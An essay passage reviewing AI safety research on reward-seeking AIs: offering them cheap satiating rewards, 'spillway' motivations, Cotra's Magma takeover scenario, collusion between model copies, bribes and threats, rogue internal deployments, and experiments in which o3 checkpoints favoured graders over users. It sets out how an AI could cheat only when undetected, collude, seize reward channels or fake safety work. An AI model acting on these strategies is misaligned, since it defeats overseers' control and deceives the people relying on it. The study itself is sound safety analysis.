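This is very weak evidence about whether the model wants reward. Mallen was using the chat interface and had no training reward to offer. In the first attempt he accidentally made the donation at least as good as any outcome of the gamble, a mistake he corrected in the second. He didn't vary the payment to find the point of indifference. The model also learned from the draft what he was looking for, and he suspects from its reasoning that it thought such a preference would be unwelcome. Its answers could therefore have come from a model that lacks the preference or from one that is hiding it.

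(The published transcript names the Against Malaria Foundation as the model's choice, while the essay says the money went to GiveDirectly. An AI that was checking whether people honour such deals might want an explanation.)

### One want that is never satisfied

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the more complicated an AI's goals are, the more likely it is that at least one of them has no limit, and that the AI will want to use any remaining resources on that one. Human wants are insatiable as a whole for the same reason: a person with enough oxygen stops wanting more of it but may never stop wanting to improve the world. Even an AI that only wanted a particular car to be red could use more resources to guard it against anyone with blue paint. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI that could be satisfied with a few solar systems might still destroy humanity while acquiring them, much as people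 destroy chimpanzees' habitat without wishing the chimpanzees any harm.

This argument is strong for a superintelligence that can take whatever it wants. Its p in the rule is close to 1, and Mallen agrees that satiation wouldn't restrain it for long. For a weaker AI, it matters how much weight the AI gives to the insatiable want.

Suppose reward makes up 90% of what an AI cares about, and the other 10% is an ambition that only a takeover would satisfy. If it gets the offer worth 0.94, cooperating is worth 0.9 × 0.94, or about 0.85, so a takeover is worth trying only if its chance of success is above about 85%. Without satiation, the same offer would be worth 0.40, and the threshold would fall to 0.9 × 0.40, or 36%. The AI is insatiable in that it would always accept more reward, but it wouldn't necessarily risk everything to get more.

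The calculation assumes that fully achieving the ambition is worth only 10% of the total. If the ambition's value instead grows in proportion to resources, and the AI could gain a whole galaxy, the ambition could outweigh reward even if the AI gives it only a tiny weight. So the objection depends partly on whether the AI's other wants have diminishing returns, which Forethought's proposal tries to bring about.

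### What satiation leaves in charge

The same AI could become more dangerous in its everyday work. Before its reward was guaranteed, any effort it put into sabotage might have lowered its score. Afterwards, undetectable sabotage doesn't reduce its reward, so the 10% of its motivation that is a desire for power can determine what it does whenever it is safe from discovery. Mallen thinks such an AI would act roughly as if ambition were its only motive, except that it would be more afraid of getting caught. He compares it to a population fundamentally opposed to its government, which has more time to organise a rebellion once people no longer have to struggle for food.

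If the other 10% were a wish to be honest and helpful, satiation would let that wish guide the AI's everyday work instead. Satiation is therefore a good idea only if developers have reason to think almost all of an AI's unwanted motives are cheap to satisfy. Showing this is harder than finding one such motive. Mallen replies that alignment researchers already look for ambitious motives, and that he would worry less about an early AI that is too weak to take over but could do useful safety work. He also suggests satiating only some copies of an AI, so developers don't depend entirely on one approach.

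Satisfying an AI could also leave developers with fewer real examples of misbehaviour, which they could have used to test safety methods or persuade others that there was a problem. They might become too willing to dismiss strange behaviour as a harmless appetite. Mallen still doesn't think developers should leave near-term risks in place to collect evidence.

In a LessWrong discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, one participant argues that the help people could buy from AIs would reduce future risk much more than catching AIs in a failed takeover attempt, and would avoid the chance that an attempt succeeds. Another expects such deals to produce much less compelling evidence than a failed attempt would. If an AI confessed in return for payment, people might wonder whether it had said what they wanted to hear, while a break-in would be harder to dismiss.

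### Whether the AI would believe the promise

The AI has to trust people to deliver its reward, and it can't easily check that they will. The reward for an episode may arrive only after the AI's last action, and the AI may not remember earlier rewards. Mallen also points out that developers have a lot of control over what an AI believes, so it could reasonably suspect that they planted any particular belief, including the belief that they have always delivered the reward before.

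The AI might be most suspicious when the stakes are highest, such as when developers are about to finish a project for which they needed its trust. It may think they no longer have a reason to keep their word. If it expects them to break the final promise, it may also doubt the one before it, since keeping that one would no longer protect any future cooperation. Mallen thinks developers would still have plenty of reason to give the AI rewards that are so easy to provide, and that they should set up systems that make their commitments more credible.

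The payments' small size helps. People have little to gain by cheating an AI out of a few cents, while a promise of half the universe would be hard to believe. Forethought recommends public commitments and a long record of keeping them. It also suggests paying perhaps tens, hundreds or thousands of times the minimum, which would leave room for error about how much the AI trusts people or how risk-averse it is. (It adds that future AIs may matter morally, which could be a reason to pay them more anyway.)

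Developers might build trust during training and then lie about rewards once the AI is in use. In his essay on fitness seekers, Mallen doubts the lie would go undetected for long. He expects AIs advanced enough to speed up AI research to keep learning from their work, if only through notes shared between copies, and so to discover the lie. The AIs would then have reason to disbelieve later offers. Even if the deception worked on the first AI, it could make future AIs harder to satisfy.

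None of this shows that q would be near 0.95. But q depends partly on how developers behave, and they can start keeping their promises before an AI is powerful enough for those promises to matter.

### Whether a satisfied AI would still work

Reward may keep an AI trying after its code has failed the tests ten times. If it already has nearly all the reward it can get, it might stop early. Mallen says his reviewers disagreed most about this. Some had trouble imagining why satiation would make an AI less useful, while others thought it was almost certain to.

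In theory, developers can guarantee a reward of 0.99 out of 1 and let the last 0.01 depend on the quality of the work. An AI that cares only about reward should still want that last 0.01, but even a slight preference for finishing quickly could outweigh it. Suppose finishing quickly is worth 0.02 to the AI, and trying again would raise its chance of passing the tests from 50% to 90%. Without the guarantee, trying again adds 0.40 to its expected reward, so it tries again, but with the guarantee it would gain only 0.4 × 0.01, or 0.004, so it stops.

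Mallen argues that laziness would also be a somewhat reassuring sign. An AI that won't work for a small bonus may not pursue reward single-mindedly enough to take over for it. If so, satiation would reduce usefulness most in the cases where it added the least safety. But an AI might also do poor work on purpose because, once its desire for reward was satisfied, a more dangerous motive drove its behavior, and this could look like laziness.

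Satiation could also improve an AI's work, particularly when the work is hard to check. Suppose an AI mostly wants to help, but training has given it some desire for reward that leads it to hide mistakes. With its reward guaranteed, it has less reason to hide them. Mallen thinks developers might then want to drop the bonus, so that the AI doesn't have to think about how anyone will grade it. Developers could measure the effect on tasks that are easy to check, but they would have to infer it on the rest.

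### Whether training would raise its demands

Developers could train a satiated AI to work as hard as it did before, but this might change what satisfies it. Mallen calls this "hedonic adaptation", after people's tendency to get used to good fortune. To work hard for the last hundredth of its reward, an AI may have to start treating that hundredth as very important. If it then valued the same reward at 0.70 instead of 0.99, its threshold for a takeover would drop from 94% to 67%.

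Developers could measure the AI's preferences again after training and adjust what they offer it. This would help if the AI now wanted something else they could easily provide, but not if nothing they could easily provide would satisfy it. Mallen concedes that making an AI easy to satisfy may fundamentally conflict with making it try hard.

In *Greed Is Learned*, Che and Wu (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model that could see a measure of its own payoff. The trained model pursued the displayed payoff even in kinds of task it hadn't trained on, and sacrificed the real task to do so. Che and Wu describe it as addicted. This supports the concern that rewarding a model for pursuing a visible number can make it pursue that number more widely, but it doesn't show what would happen to a model that developers had already satiated.

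A limit on reward doesn't guarantee good results in training, either. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained small agents to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides the reward for reaching the goal, an agent received reward for relieving three artificial needs. Each need started at 0.5, and the agent's total discomfort was the sum of their squares:

0.5² + 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.75

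The reward for each step was the fall in discomfort. Over an episode, these falls add up to the starting discomfort minus the final discomfort, so the agent could never get more than 0.75 from them. Metoyer then gave some agents a button that immediately reset all their needs to zero. Agents learned the task in 71 of 80 runs without the button, but in only 2 with it.

The agents chose comfort even though they could have earned more reward by reaching the goal. In each of 200 sampled layouts, Metoyer found a way to reach the goal that earned more than 0.75. The best plan was to press the button once or twice and still finish the task, but the agents with the button never learned this and kept acting almost at random. Subtracting 0.1 from the reward for each press restored task performance in every run.

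These agents are far simpler than language models, and they could satisfy themselves at any time, whereas Mallen wants developers to control the reward. Metoyer's result is therefore more a warning about the learning process than evidence that a satisfied AI would be lazy. An agent can fail to learn a task because easy reward is available, even if that reward is strictly limited and completing the task would earn more.

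### Giving an AI a cheap want on purpose

In Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, Woodruff and Mallen propose that developers try to give an AI a desire they know how to satisfy. They expect faulty graders to reinforce some unwanted motive during training, and would prefer it to be a simple desire to score well on the current task. This desire is the "spillway", named after the channel that safely releases excess water from a reservoir before it damages the dam. Once the AI is deployed, developers would tell it that its score is 1 whatever it does, in the hope that its better motives then guide its behavior.

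The AI would ideally want no more than the maximum score, care only about the current episode, believe what its developers say about scoring, and keep these traits throughout its deployment. It would also ignore scores that outsiders offered it.

Woodruff and Mallen define the score as what the developers' chosen function gives the work, rather than a number in a database. They compare this to a student who cares about deserving a good grade and isn't troubled if the teacher writes it down wrongly. An AI that wants a high score in this sense would gain nothing by editing the recorded score, which makes it safer than a reward seeker in the strict sense. Developers could also satisfy it by choosing a function that always returns 1. They might let the AI read that function, and reserve part of its instructions for statements that are always literally true, since many tests and training tasks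 involve deceiving it.

The plan could go wrong if the desire for score replaced the AI's better motives during training, because satiation would then leave little to guide it. The plan might also make the AI hack earlier and more often, or lead it to associate its skills with seeking score and use them less once satisfied. Nor would the plan stop a model from cheating by habit. If a model had learned in training to exit a program early whenever the tests looked hard, it would still do so when promised a perfect score. Woodruff and Mallen hope that training would mostly strengthen a strong desire for score instead of such habits, and that developers could more easily spot and remove the habits that remained.

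A later post, *Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"*, describes a first test on Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model. Researchers trained the model on invented documents about PRISM-4, an AI with a mild desire for a score of 1 that stops affecting its behaviour once satisfied. They then showed the model 200 examples in which PRISM-4, told that this desire was unsatisfied, decided to cheat on a coding task.

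Next, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the model on 93 programming problems, each with one faulty test. Correct code would fail that test, but the model could see the tests and store the expected answers. They told the model that it was unsatiated during this training, then that it was satiated on ten problems held out for evaluation. They compared this with inoculation prompting, which involves telling a model during training that hacking is acceptable, so that it doesn't learn to hack when nobody has asked it to.

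| Training method | Hacking rate in the final test |
|---|---|
| Desire for score, with the 200 examples | About 10% |
| Desire for score, without the examples | About 100% |
| Best instruction that allowed hacking in general | About 50% |
| Instruction that named the exact hack | About 0% |

The comparison favours the desire for score, because the models with inoculation prompts got no extra training beforehand. Naming the exact hack worked best, but developers who already know about a hack can often detect and penalise it directly. The examples also showed the kind of hack the model later used, an advantage developers might not have in practice.

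The 10% result is what we would expect from satiation, but a simpler possible explanation is that the model learned to cheat only when its instructions contained the word "unsatiated". Commenters on the post suggested training with one unrelated phrase and testing with another to see whether cheating fell just as much. The researchers also found that the unsatiated model still cheated on simple tasks with correct tests, where an honest solution would have earned full marks. This suggests that the training had not produced the intended motive of wanting a high score.

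The experiment also couldn't show whether satiation makes a model work less hard. Every problem in the reinforcement learning had a faulty test, so training taught the model no useful skills that it might have failed to use once satiated.

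## How an AI with a modest goal could still take control

An AI that wants only a high score, which developers could give it for a few cents, might still help take control away from people. It could decide that taking reward by force is safer than relying on its developers for it. It could work for someone else who promises it reward, or it could stop wanting reward and develop a more ambitious goal. In Redwood Research's essay on the risks from fitness seekers, Mallen estimates that these possibilities, together with work that looks good but isn't, make up most of the danger from misaligned AIs that are not schemers.

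### Punishment that teaches patience

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Ajeya Cotra imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex to do scientific research. Alex first learns to predict and imitate, then goes through reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks, with many of its rewards coming from human judges. Cotra assumes that Magma races to build the most powerful model it can, that this kind of training eventually produces an AI able to transform science, and that Magma's safety work only makes Alex behave well in everyday situations and in tests. She doesn't claim that Magma's haste and its weak safety work are realistic. She wanted to see what would happen if nobody made a special effort to prevent a takeover, and concluded that a takeover would then be more likely than not. (In the comments she put her overall probability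 of disaster from AI at about 25%.)

Alex comes to understand how Magma trains it and what its judges like. The judges make mistakes, so Alex can sometimes score higher by misleading them. Cotra points out that if the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have scored higher by hiding what it knew about the solar system than by reporting it. An honest Alex could at best match the score of one that deliberately pursued a high score, and only if Magma managed to remove every situation in which deception raises the score.

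Now suppose that when Magma catches Alex cheating, it goes back and replaces the reward with a penalty. In the date-sorting example, honest work earned 8 and storing the test answers earned 13. Say Magma changes the 13 to −20 whenever it discovers a trick. For illustration, Magma has a 50% chance of discovering each trick in half of those open to Alex, and a 2% chance for each of the rest.

| Strategy | Reward when tricks are easy to catch | Reward when tricks are hard to catch | Average |
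|---|---|---|---|
| Never cheats | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Always cheats | −3.5 | 12.3 | 4.4 |
| Cheats only when discovery is unlikely | 8 | 12.3 | 10.2 |

The penalty changes the best strategy from cheating every time to cheating selectively, so most of the misbehaviour Magma can detect will disappear. A harsher penalty helps, but it would have to be about −237 to make honesty as good as the tricks with a 2% risk, and no penalty discourages a trick that nobody discovers.

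Magma could also set traps, such as a fake opportunity to hack the judges' website. Cotra expects these to make Alex more cautious in general. But as Alex learns things that no person knows, it will find some opportunities that it can be fairly sure aren't traps, such as a security flaw that it could recognise only through its own research on computer hardware.

Magma then puts hundreds of thousands of copies of Alex to work, and they speed up science so much that Magma's researchers can't follow it. Cotra compares the researchers to somebody from 1700 watching a sped-up film of everything that happened until 2022. The researchers can still send rewards, but only based on crude signs such as rising profits. If Alex had permanent control of its reward, it could always give itself the maximum. Magma can't offer that while it is still training Alex, because a model that always gets the maximum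 reward has no pressure to improve. As the copies become more capable, a takeover becomes more likely to succeed, until attempting one is worth more to them than continued obedience. A quick and complete takeover is also the only trick that people can't punish afterwards.

Alex's next step would depend on what it counts as reward. If it wants a high number in a database, it could seize the data centre, change the number and guard it. If the number counts only when certain people enter it, Alex could take those people hostage. If it wants them to believe it is doing well, it could show them fake records.

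In the comments, Turner challenged the claim about motives. He asked why an AI would seek reward unless it already wanted reward, and noted that neuroscientists know about rewarding brain stimulation but don't use it on themselves. Cotra answered that her claim is about behaviour. She argued that working out what scores best should beat other strategies in training, whatever Alex ultimately wants. She also expects most other motives to lead to a takeover attempt, since few goals are better served by staying under someone else's control.

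Training might also give Alex a lasting aversion to deception while it is still too unskilled to get away with it. Most people who learn as children not to steal don't reconsider as adults, when they could do it safely. Cotra doubts that this aversion would survive thousands of occasions on which deception was rewarded, and a model that has read about reinforcement learning may never go through a naive stage in which the aversion could form. Her doubt is reasonable, but nobody had tested it on a model like Alex when she wrote.

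Another commenter, Peter McCluskey, thought Alex would probably care mostly about near-term results, because they are easier to train on. Cotra replied that Magma would naturally correct old rewards as it learned more about the results, which would teach Alex to care about its final recorded reward, which might come months later. McCluskey agreed that this came fairly close to what a major danger would require. Alex's patience in Cotra's scenario therefore comes partly from editing old rewards, a practice Carlsmith warned against.

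Magma has better options than punishment. Mallen thinks visible misbehaviour could give developers the evidence to justify a pause, or to pay for slower and more careful training, and that this might well produce a safe model instead of one that hides its misbehaviour better. Magma could also satiate Alex if it stopped training Alex before putting it to work, because Magma could then give Alex full reward without losing anything. Cotra's scenario excludes these options by assuming that Magma keeps racing and training, so it describes what happens to a company that takes the easiest response each time.

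### When force looks more reliable than people

An AI that wants very little may still doubt that it will get it. In Redwood Research's essay, Mallen shares some of the scepticism that wanting reward on one episode would directly motivate an AI to take over the world. But he thinks an AI able to overpower people might find taking over more reliable than trusting them to provide the reward, especially if AI has by then severely disrupted the balance of power. For example, the company that promised the reward could go out of business, or a government could seize its computers.

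Under the earlier rule for cooperation, if the AI's confidence that it will be rewarded for cooperating falls from 95% to 60%, a takeover becomes worthwhile at a 59% chance of success instead of 94%. This threshold doesn't depend on how much the AI wants. An AI that would be as content with a 1 in a database as with a galaxy still prefers the more reliable way of getting what it wants.

The AI's chance of success may rise over the same period. Mallen suggests that earlier models could leave a company full of reports, tests and code that look fine but that nobody really understands. A later model could then steer the project in a direction its developers don't want, perhaps without needing to fight anyone, and they would see nothing wrong until it was too late to stop.

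An AI would take this route only if the unstable period mattered to it. An AI that gets its reward within the hour and cares about nothing later has no stake in whether the company exists next month. An AI that cares about later outcomes would have such a stake, and Mallen finds it hard to imagine it trusting people to look after its interests once they have built far more powerful systems.

Developers could lengthen that horizon without intending to. They may want to train their AIs on real work to correct the sloppy results they will notice there. In one method Mallen describes, they would reward each action according to its estimated contribution to the success of the whole deployment. An AI trained this way might treat the entire deployment as a single episode, which would remove much of the selfishness that keeps its copies from cooperating and give it months to act.

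Mallen notes that an AI that is easy to satisfy needn't overthrow humanity to get what it wants, and that securing one database might be enough. This is somewhat reassuring, but the AI's hold on the database would be secure only as long as people couldn't take it back. If the AI expects them to try, it has a reason to seize more control.

Developers can greatly weaken an AI's reason to use force by rewarding it quickly. An AI that already has its full reward for a finished task, and doesn't care whether anyone changes the record later, has nothing left to protect. Quick rewards don't help with an AI that wants its reward to stay on record forever or wants to keep being rewarded for years.

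Mallen also doubts that an AI powerful enough to take this route would still be a fitness seeker. By then, developers may be designing an AI's thinking directly instead of selecting for behaviour, and competition or reflection may have replaced its modest aims with larger ones. He therefore expects enforcement to become a major threat only once the AIs are very capable and have a lot of power within the company.

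### Selfish copies that pool their efforts

One instance with a short episode may lack the time and access to seize its reward channel, but a thousand instances working together might manage it. Each seeks reward only for itself, but any instance that gained control of the channel could give full reward to all the others.

Redwood Research's essay on types of fitness seeker describes two obstacles to such a plot. Mallen discusses them for an AI that cares only about the return on a single action, but the reasoning also applies to selfish instances.

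One obstacle is what economists call the free-rider problem, because every instance would like the others to take the risks. Suppose each instance expects a reward of 0.6 from ordinary work, and the plot has a 50% chance of raising that to 1. An instance that helps barely changes the plot's chance of success, but runs a 1% risk that developers catch it and give it 0. If the winners reward everybody, an instance that does nothing can expect 0.8, while one that helps can expect only 0.99 × 0.8, or 0.792. Each does better by holding back, so the plot never starts.

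The winners could solve it by rewarding only those who helped. Holding back would then be worth 0.6 and helping would still be worth 0.792. They would have to work out who had helped, and Mallen points out that their judgement might be quite flawed. In this example it can be very flawed:

| Whom the winners reward | Expected reward for helping | Expected reward for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody | 0.792 | 0.8 |
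| All helpers and nobody else | 0.792 | 0.6 |
| Half of the helpers and, by mistake, 40% of the rest | 0.693 | 0.68 |

Even in the last row, helping is slightly better. But if the risk of discovery were 5% instead of 1%, helping would be worth only 0.665 in that row, and the instances would hold back again.

The other obstacle is that the winners may not pay. Philosophers call this problem Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds a man stranded in the desert and offers to take him to town if he will pay her $100 when they get there. He would gladly promise, but once in town he has no selfish reason to pay. If the driver can tell that he won't, she leaves him in the desert, and both are worse off than if he had been willing to pay.

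An instance that has just gained control of the reward channel is in the same position as the hitchhiker in town. It has what it wanted, and rewarding the other instances won't bring it anything more. Mallen says that reinforcement learning should, in theory, favour agents that follow causal decision theory, meaning they judge an action only by what it will cause. Such agents don't repay past help just because they received it. If the other instances know this, they won't help in the first place.

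Unlike the hitchhiker, who saves $100 by breaking his promise, the AI gains almost nothing by breaking its own. Suppose that rewarding a helper takes away a millionth of the winner's own reward and adds 0.4 to the helper's. A winner that cared about the helper's reward one hundred-thousandth as much as its own would keep the promise. Mallen thinks that caring slightly about the others would be enough, and so would a rough habit of honouring deals that benefit everyone and require little sacrifice. Because rewarding helpers takes so little, the winners can also offer each one the maximum reward. This eases the free-rider problem, since each helper then has enough to gain to outweigh a small risk.

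The helpers also have to want a reward that arrives late. Their episodes may be over by the time anyone controls the channel, so the winner would have to change their scores retroactively or train on their old transcripts. An instance that counts only what the grader records before its episode ends would gain nothing from either.

Any of the instances could also report the plot for a reward, as a selfish monitor would. If each of 1,000 instances had an independent 0.5% chance of doing so, the chance that none would is below 1%. This calculation depends on independence, but copies of one model tend to reason alike, so they may all report the plot or all keep quiet. The selfish models in Kundu and colleagues' experiments often cooperated when they knew that the other player decided as they did.

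Mallen concludes that cooperation between selfish instances is quite plausible, even though it would require some complicated bargaining. He takes little comfort from the obstacles because the arguments for them fail so easily. Agents already cooperated on a large scale in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, though they weren't necessarily selfish reward seekers. According to Cotra, investigators found that those agents had developed a universal cheat.

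### Promises from somebody else

Others can bribe an AI with the same small rewards that developers use to satisfy it. A rival company, a thief or another AI could promise it reward in exchange for its help. In Redwood Research's account, an occasional instance with large ambitions might recruit modest ones by promising to reward them after it takes over, perhaps in hidden messages or in a shared memory that people can't read. The promise would be believable as long as the ambitious instance looked capable of winning, because the reward would take so little to provide. Many AIs that don't want power could then do as much damage as schemers.

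How tempting the bribe is depends on what the AI already has. Suppose that the rival will pay a reward of 1 if it wins, and that helping it carries a 10% risk that the developers find out and give the AI nothing. If r is the chance that the rival both wins and keeps its word, and D is the reward the AI can expect from its developers, helping is worth

r × 1 + (1 − r) × 0.9 × D

If the rival leaves the AI's reward alone, refusing is worth D. When D is 0.40, as in the earlier examples of ordinary grading, the AI should help if r is above about 6%. When D is 0.94, as for the satiated AI that trusted its developers, r has to be above 61%, so satiation makes the AI much harder to bribe.

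A rival could add a threat. Carl Shulman raised this possibility in the comments on Cotra's essay. Once an AI has learned that people can change old rewards, it may worry that if other AIs take over without its help, they will set its past rewards low to punish it. Refusing would then be worth only (1 − r) × D, and the thresholds change:

| Reward expected from developers | Rival only promises | Rival also threatens to set the reward to 0 |
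|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 6% | 4% |
| 0.94 | 61% | 9% |

A satiated AI has nearly as much reason to give in to a threat as an unsatiated one, because it has more to lose. Satiation still protects it from threats if it doesn't care about changes to its past rewards or is confident that the developers will stay in control.

The rival may never need to contact the AI to get its help. Mallen calls this possibility a response to distant incentives. Whoever ends up in power might want AIs to have had a reason to help them, and might reward past help because doing so takes so few resources. An AI that expects this could start working for the probable winner now, but it would have to care about rewards that could come years later.

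In a stranger version, the future power runs simulations of the AI's present situation and rewards the simulated copies that act in its favour. Suppose it runs 99 simulations and the AI can't distinguish them from the original. If the AI considers itself equally likely to be any of the 100, it will think there is a 99% chance that it is in a simulation and that the future power controls its reward. Carlsmith points out that even an AI that cares only about the current episode could be swayed this way, because the simulated reward would arrive within the episode. Mallen thinks influence from adversaries who never communicate with the AI is plausible but quite uncertain. Such influence requires the AI to take an unusual chain of reasoning seriously and to guess correctly what the eventual winner would want.

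Mallen expects distant incentives to matter most when the stakes are highest. An AI with access to a company's most powerful system has good reason to think many people would like to influence it. It may also suspect that such a dramatic situation isn't what it seems, especially if training has taught it to look out for tests.

Promises from rivals face the same problem of trust as promises from developers, but a company can build up a record of rewarding AIs over years, which a thief lacks. Developers can also make their continued control look likely, which would turn distant incentives in their favour. Giving the AI false beliefs about who will win might have a similar effect, but would make it worse at giving strategic advice. Mallen also suggests training copies of the AI in situations that look identical, under reward functions designed by different people, and deploying only the copy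 that learned from the developers' own rewards. He hopes this AI would respond only to incentives from the developers.

### From wanting reward to wanting influence

Developers who train against the signs that their AI seeks reward select for one that gets high reward and looks aligned when they inspect it. Redwood Research's essay on types of fitness seeker argues that this could leave them with a schemer, an influence seeker, or a reward seeker that hides better.

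Mallen describes how naturally a reward seeker could become an influence seeker, which will give up reward to avoid being removed. An AI might always have survived training by earning reward, then face a test in which high reward would clearly get it removed. It may see little difference between this removal and the kind it has always avoided, and so give up the reward.

An AI could also become an influence seeker without developers selecting against anything. For example, if a schemer's unused reasoning about its distant goal fades during training, the AI might keep trying to get selected without remembering why.

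A technical feature of training could have the same result. Many methods limit how far one update can change the probability of an action, often to about 20%. Suppose, to simplify, that this makes any result above +2 count as +2. An AI can choose between a sure +1 and a gamble with a 10% chance of +20 and a 90% chance of 0. The gamble's average reward is 2, but it contributes only 0.2 to the update on average, while the sure result contributes 1. An AI that wants to be strengthened takes the sure result, and training favours it over one that wants as much reward as possible. Mallen notes that training might instead produce an AI that wants reward but doesn't care much about very large amounts of it.

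Most influence seekers would have shorter time horizons than schemers. They care about lasting through the next round of selection or the deployment, and not necessarily about what happens decades later. They might do nothing dangerous while people can still replace them. Once they could overpower people, they would have a strong reason to do so, because nobody can replace an AI that has total power.

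Satisfying an influence seeker could make this worse. Once it has passed inspection and is in use, it may have little more influence to gain soon. A slight concern for its influence in later years, which had barely affected its choices, could then become its main motive. Mallen suggests giving such AIs safe ways to gain more influence, or a kind of retirement in which they can do what they like with their weights in an isolated data centre.

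Some influence seekers would settle for less. One that was happy to review code alongside other AIs might accept a guarantee of that role in return for revealing what it wants. But the company would still need an AI for its most important work, and if it kept selecting against every motive it could see, the next influence seeker might want that work.

### Goals that change at work

An AI's goals can also change after training. In Redwood Research's essay on risks, Mallen worries that a single instance could start pursuing an ambitious goal and pass it on to others. He thinks this is currently the most plausible way for AIs used inside a company to directly cause a catastrophic loss of control, though still an implausible one.

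The ambitious goal could appear by accident, or because somebody gave the instance an enormous task, such as advancing the field of AI. It could also grow out of a small deception. An instance that hides a failed test may then need to hide the cover-up, and each new deception gives it more to lose if people find out.

Pursuing reward may stop making sense to the AI. Suppose it has spent its whole training trying to get a high score, and then learns beyond doubt that nobody is scoring it any more. It might fall back on its other motives or start to reflect on what it really wants, rather than act as though it were still in training. Nobody can predict well what it would then pursue, and if the AI is powerful, the outcome could have a huge effect on the world.

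Once an ambitious goal exists, it has an advantage in spreading over the desire for immediate reward. An AI with a plan for the next century has every reason to recruit its copies through memory files, chat channels or shared code, while an AI that wants a high score on its current task has little reason to care what its copies will want next month. As an example of an odd trait that spread this way, Mallen mentions a period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X.

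A goal that spreads needs to appear only once. Suppose that a company runs a million instances a day and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of developing such a goal. The chance that at least one does so on a given day is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

The company can therefore test an AI thoroughly before deployment and still miss the instance that matters. But most odd instances would disappear when their task ended. For the goal to last, it would have to survive in a record that other instances read, and they would have to find it convincing, so the chance of a lasting change could be far smaller than 63%.

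Mallen is particularly concerned about what he calls rogue internal deployments, in which an AI secretly runs itself on the company's computers without supervision. It might do this for a minor reason, such as wanting to explore unobserved, but people will eventually find out unless something stops them. Having already broken the rules, the AI may find it natural to keep hiding, and it now has computing power to plan with. Long, unsupervised reasoning can also lead it to almost any conclusion. However, the secret copy knows that nobody is watching it. If it wants reward, it probably doesn't expect any, so it has no clear reason to help the instance that started it.

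Continued training would make it harder for goals to drift, because reward would keep its ordinary meaning and an instance that neglected its work for a new ambition would soon score badly. But an ambitious instance could still do good work most of the time and act on its goal only occasionally, and training would teach it when not to. Mallen also recommends checking an AI's motives throughout its deployment and trying to give it a stable character with firm limits against seeking power. How well these measures would work depends on how current and future models reason about themselves over long periods, which researchers have barely measured.

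### Work that only looks good

Mallen thinks the most immediate danger is that AIs will do safety work poorly in ways people can't detect, which doesn't require them to seize anything. Companies hope to use AIs to solve safety problems before much more powerful systems arrive, but a fitness seeker will do that work only as well as people can check it. If a safety report contains ten arguments and the grader can assess only three, the AI has a reason to perfect those three and just make the rest sound convincing. Mallen compares the result to a Potemkin village, a set of impressive facades with nothing behind them.

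Developers can test whether a new model is more capable by checking whether it does better on a benchmark that resembles real work. They have no comparable test of whether a plan will keep a future superintelligence under control. AI labour could therefore speed up capabilities research much more than safety research.

Suppose a safety problem would take people two years to solve, while capabilities also advanced by two years. If AI makes safety research twice as fast and capabilities research ten times as fast, the problem takes only one year to solve, but capabilities advance in that year by as much as they would have in ten at the old pace. People then have less time relative to the danger, even though the AI has helped with safety. They might not realise this, because the safety research would look excellent.

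Some of this could happen without any fitness seeking. A model may do poor work on hard-to-check problems, even when doing its best, because it had little useful feedback on them in training. It might also not try very hard. A model that lacks the skill needs to learn it, but a fitness seeker may already have the skill and need only a better reason to use it.

That makes some fitness seekers fairly easy to redirect. If developers build a much better grader for safety research, the AI may improve after only a little training, once it updates its beliefs about what scores well. If it trusts what developers say about scoring, telling it about the new grader might be enough. Developers could also reward work based on its long-term results. They might not have to wait for those results, because they could score each short-term forecast of the outcome against the next one, and the last forecast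 against the outcome itself. However, an AI trained to care about results far in the future may also become more responsive to bribes promised for the far future.

Mallen thinks sloppy safety research by AIs is fairly clearly catastrophic if a company's main plan is to have AIs solve the safety problem. If people instead expect to slow AI development and do the necessary research themselves, sloppy AIs might even help by delaying more powerful ones. For that to be a benefit, people would have to use the extra time, and it would have to be worth more than the harm done by so much misleading work.

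## Evidence that language models act on what they think is rewarded

The dispute over takeover matters only if training produces AIs that aim at reward. This is hard to observe, because a model that aims for a high score and one that aims to do what its developers intended will write the same code whenever the grader rewards the intended code. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed about their graders. They found that over one training run, unreleased versions of OpenAI's o3 became more inclined to side with the grader against the company's leadership, even when this meant breaking a promise.

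### Changing what a model believes

Højmark and colleagues tested what models do when the user asks for one thing and the grader rewards another. In one case, the user asked for an odd number, but data attached to the request showed that the grader rewarded even ones. A late o3 checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) disregarded the user to satisfy the grader. Across a set of such tests, two checkpoints wrote about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and acted to satisfy them in 39–42%, so checking only the written reasoning would have missed some cases.

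A capable model may recognise that it is being tested. One model wrote that it should side with users because graders would reward that, so it looked loyal to users while still pursuing a score.

Højmark and colleagues therefore put the information into the model's training. They wrote a description of an imaginary world in which, for example, OpenAI's automatic code grader gives higher scores to code with single quotation marks. A language model expanded it into about 4,600 invented documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers. In one, a speaker at a company meeting explains that OpenAI's leadership sees double quotation marks as a reflection of its core values. The researchers then trained the model under study to predict this text, much as it had first learned from ordinary writing. The documents describe only what graders reward and what people want. If they had also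 described AIs obeying the grader, the model might have copied those AIs.

Most of the experiments used three choices of coding style that have no right answer: whether to use single or double quotation marks, whether to build a list in one line or with a loop, and whether to catch errors or let them stop the program.

### Why the grader needs a rival

Early experiments gave misleading results because their documents described the preferences of only one authority. Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then trained it on documents in which EU law required the compact style. The model reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law, so it adopted the style. Similarly, a helpful model could learn that the grader likes compact code, infer that users like it too, and write it for their sake.

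The solution was to give the grader a rival with the opposite preference and train two copies of the model. In copy A's documents, the grader wants single quotation marks and the leadership wants double ones. Copy B's documents reverse this. The researchers called the method contrastive synthetic document finetuning, and it measures

gap = (rate of single quotation marks in copy A) − (rate in copy B)

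Suppose copy A uses single quotation marks 70% of the time and copy B uses them 20% of the time. The gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that always uses double quotation marks out of habit has a gap of 0, and one that follows the leadership has a negative gap.

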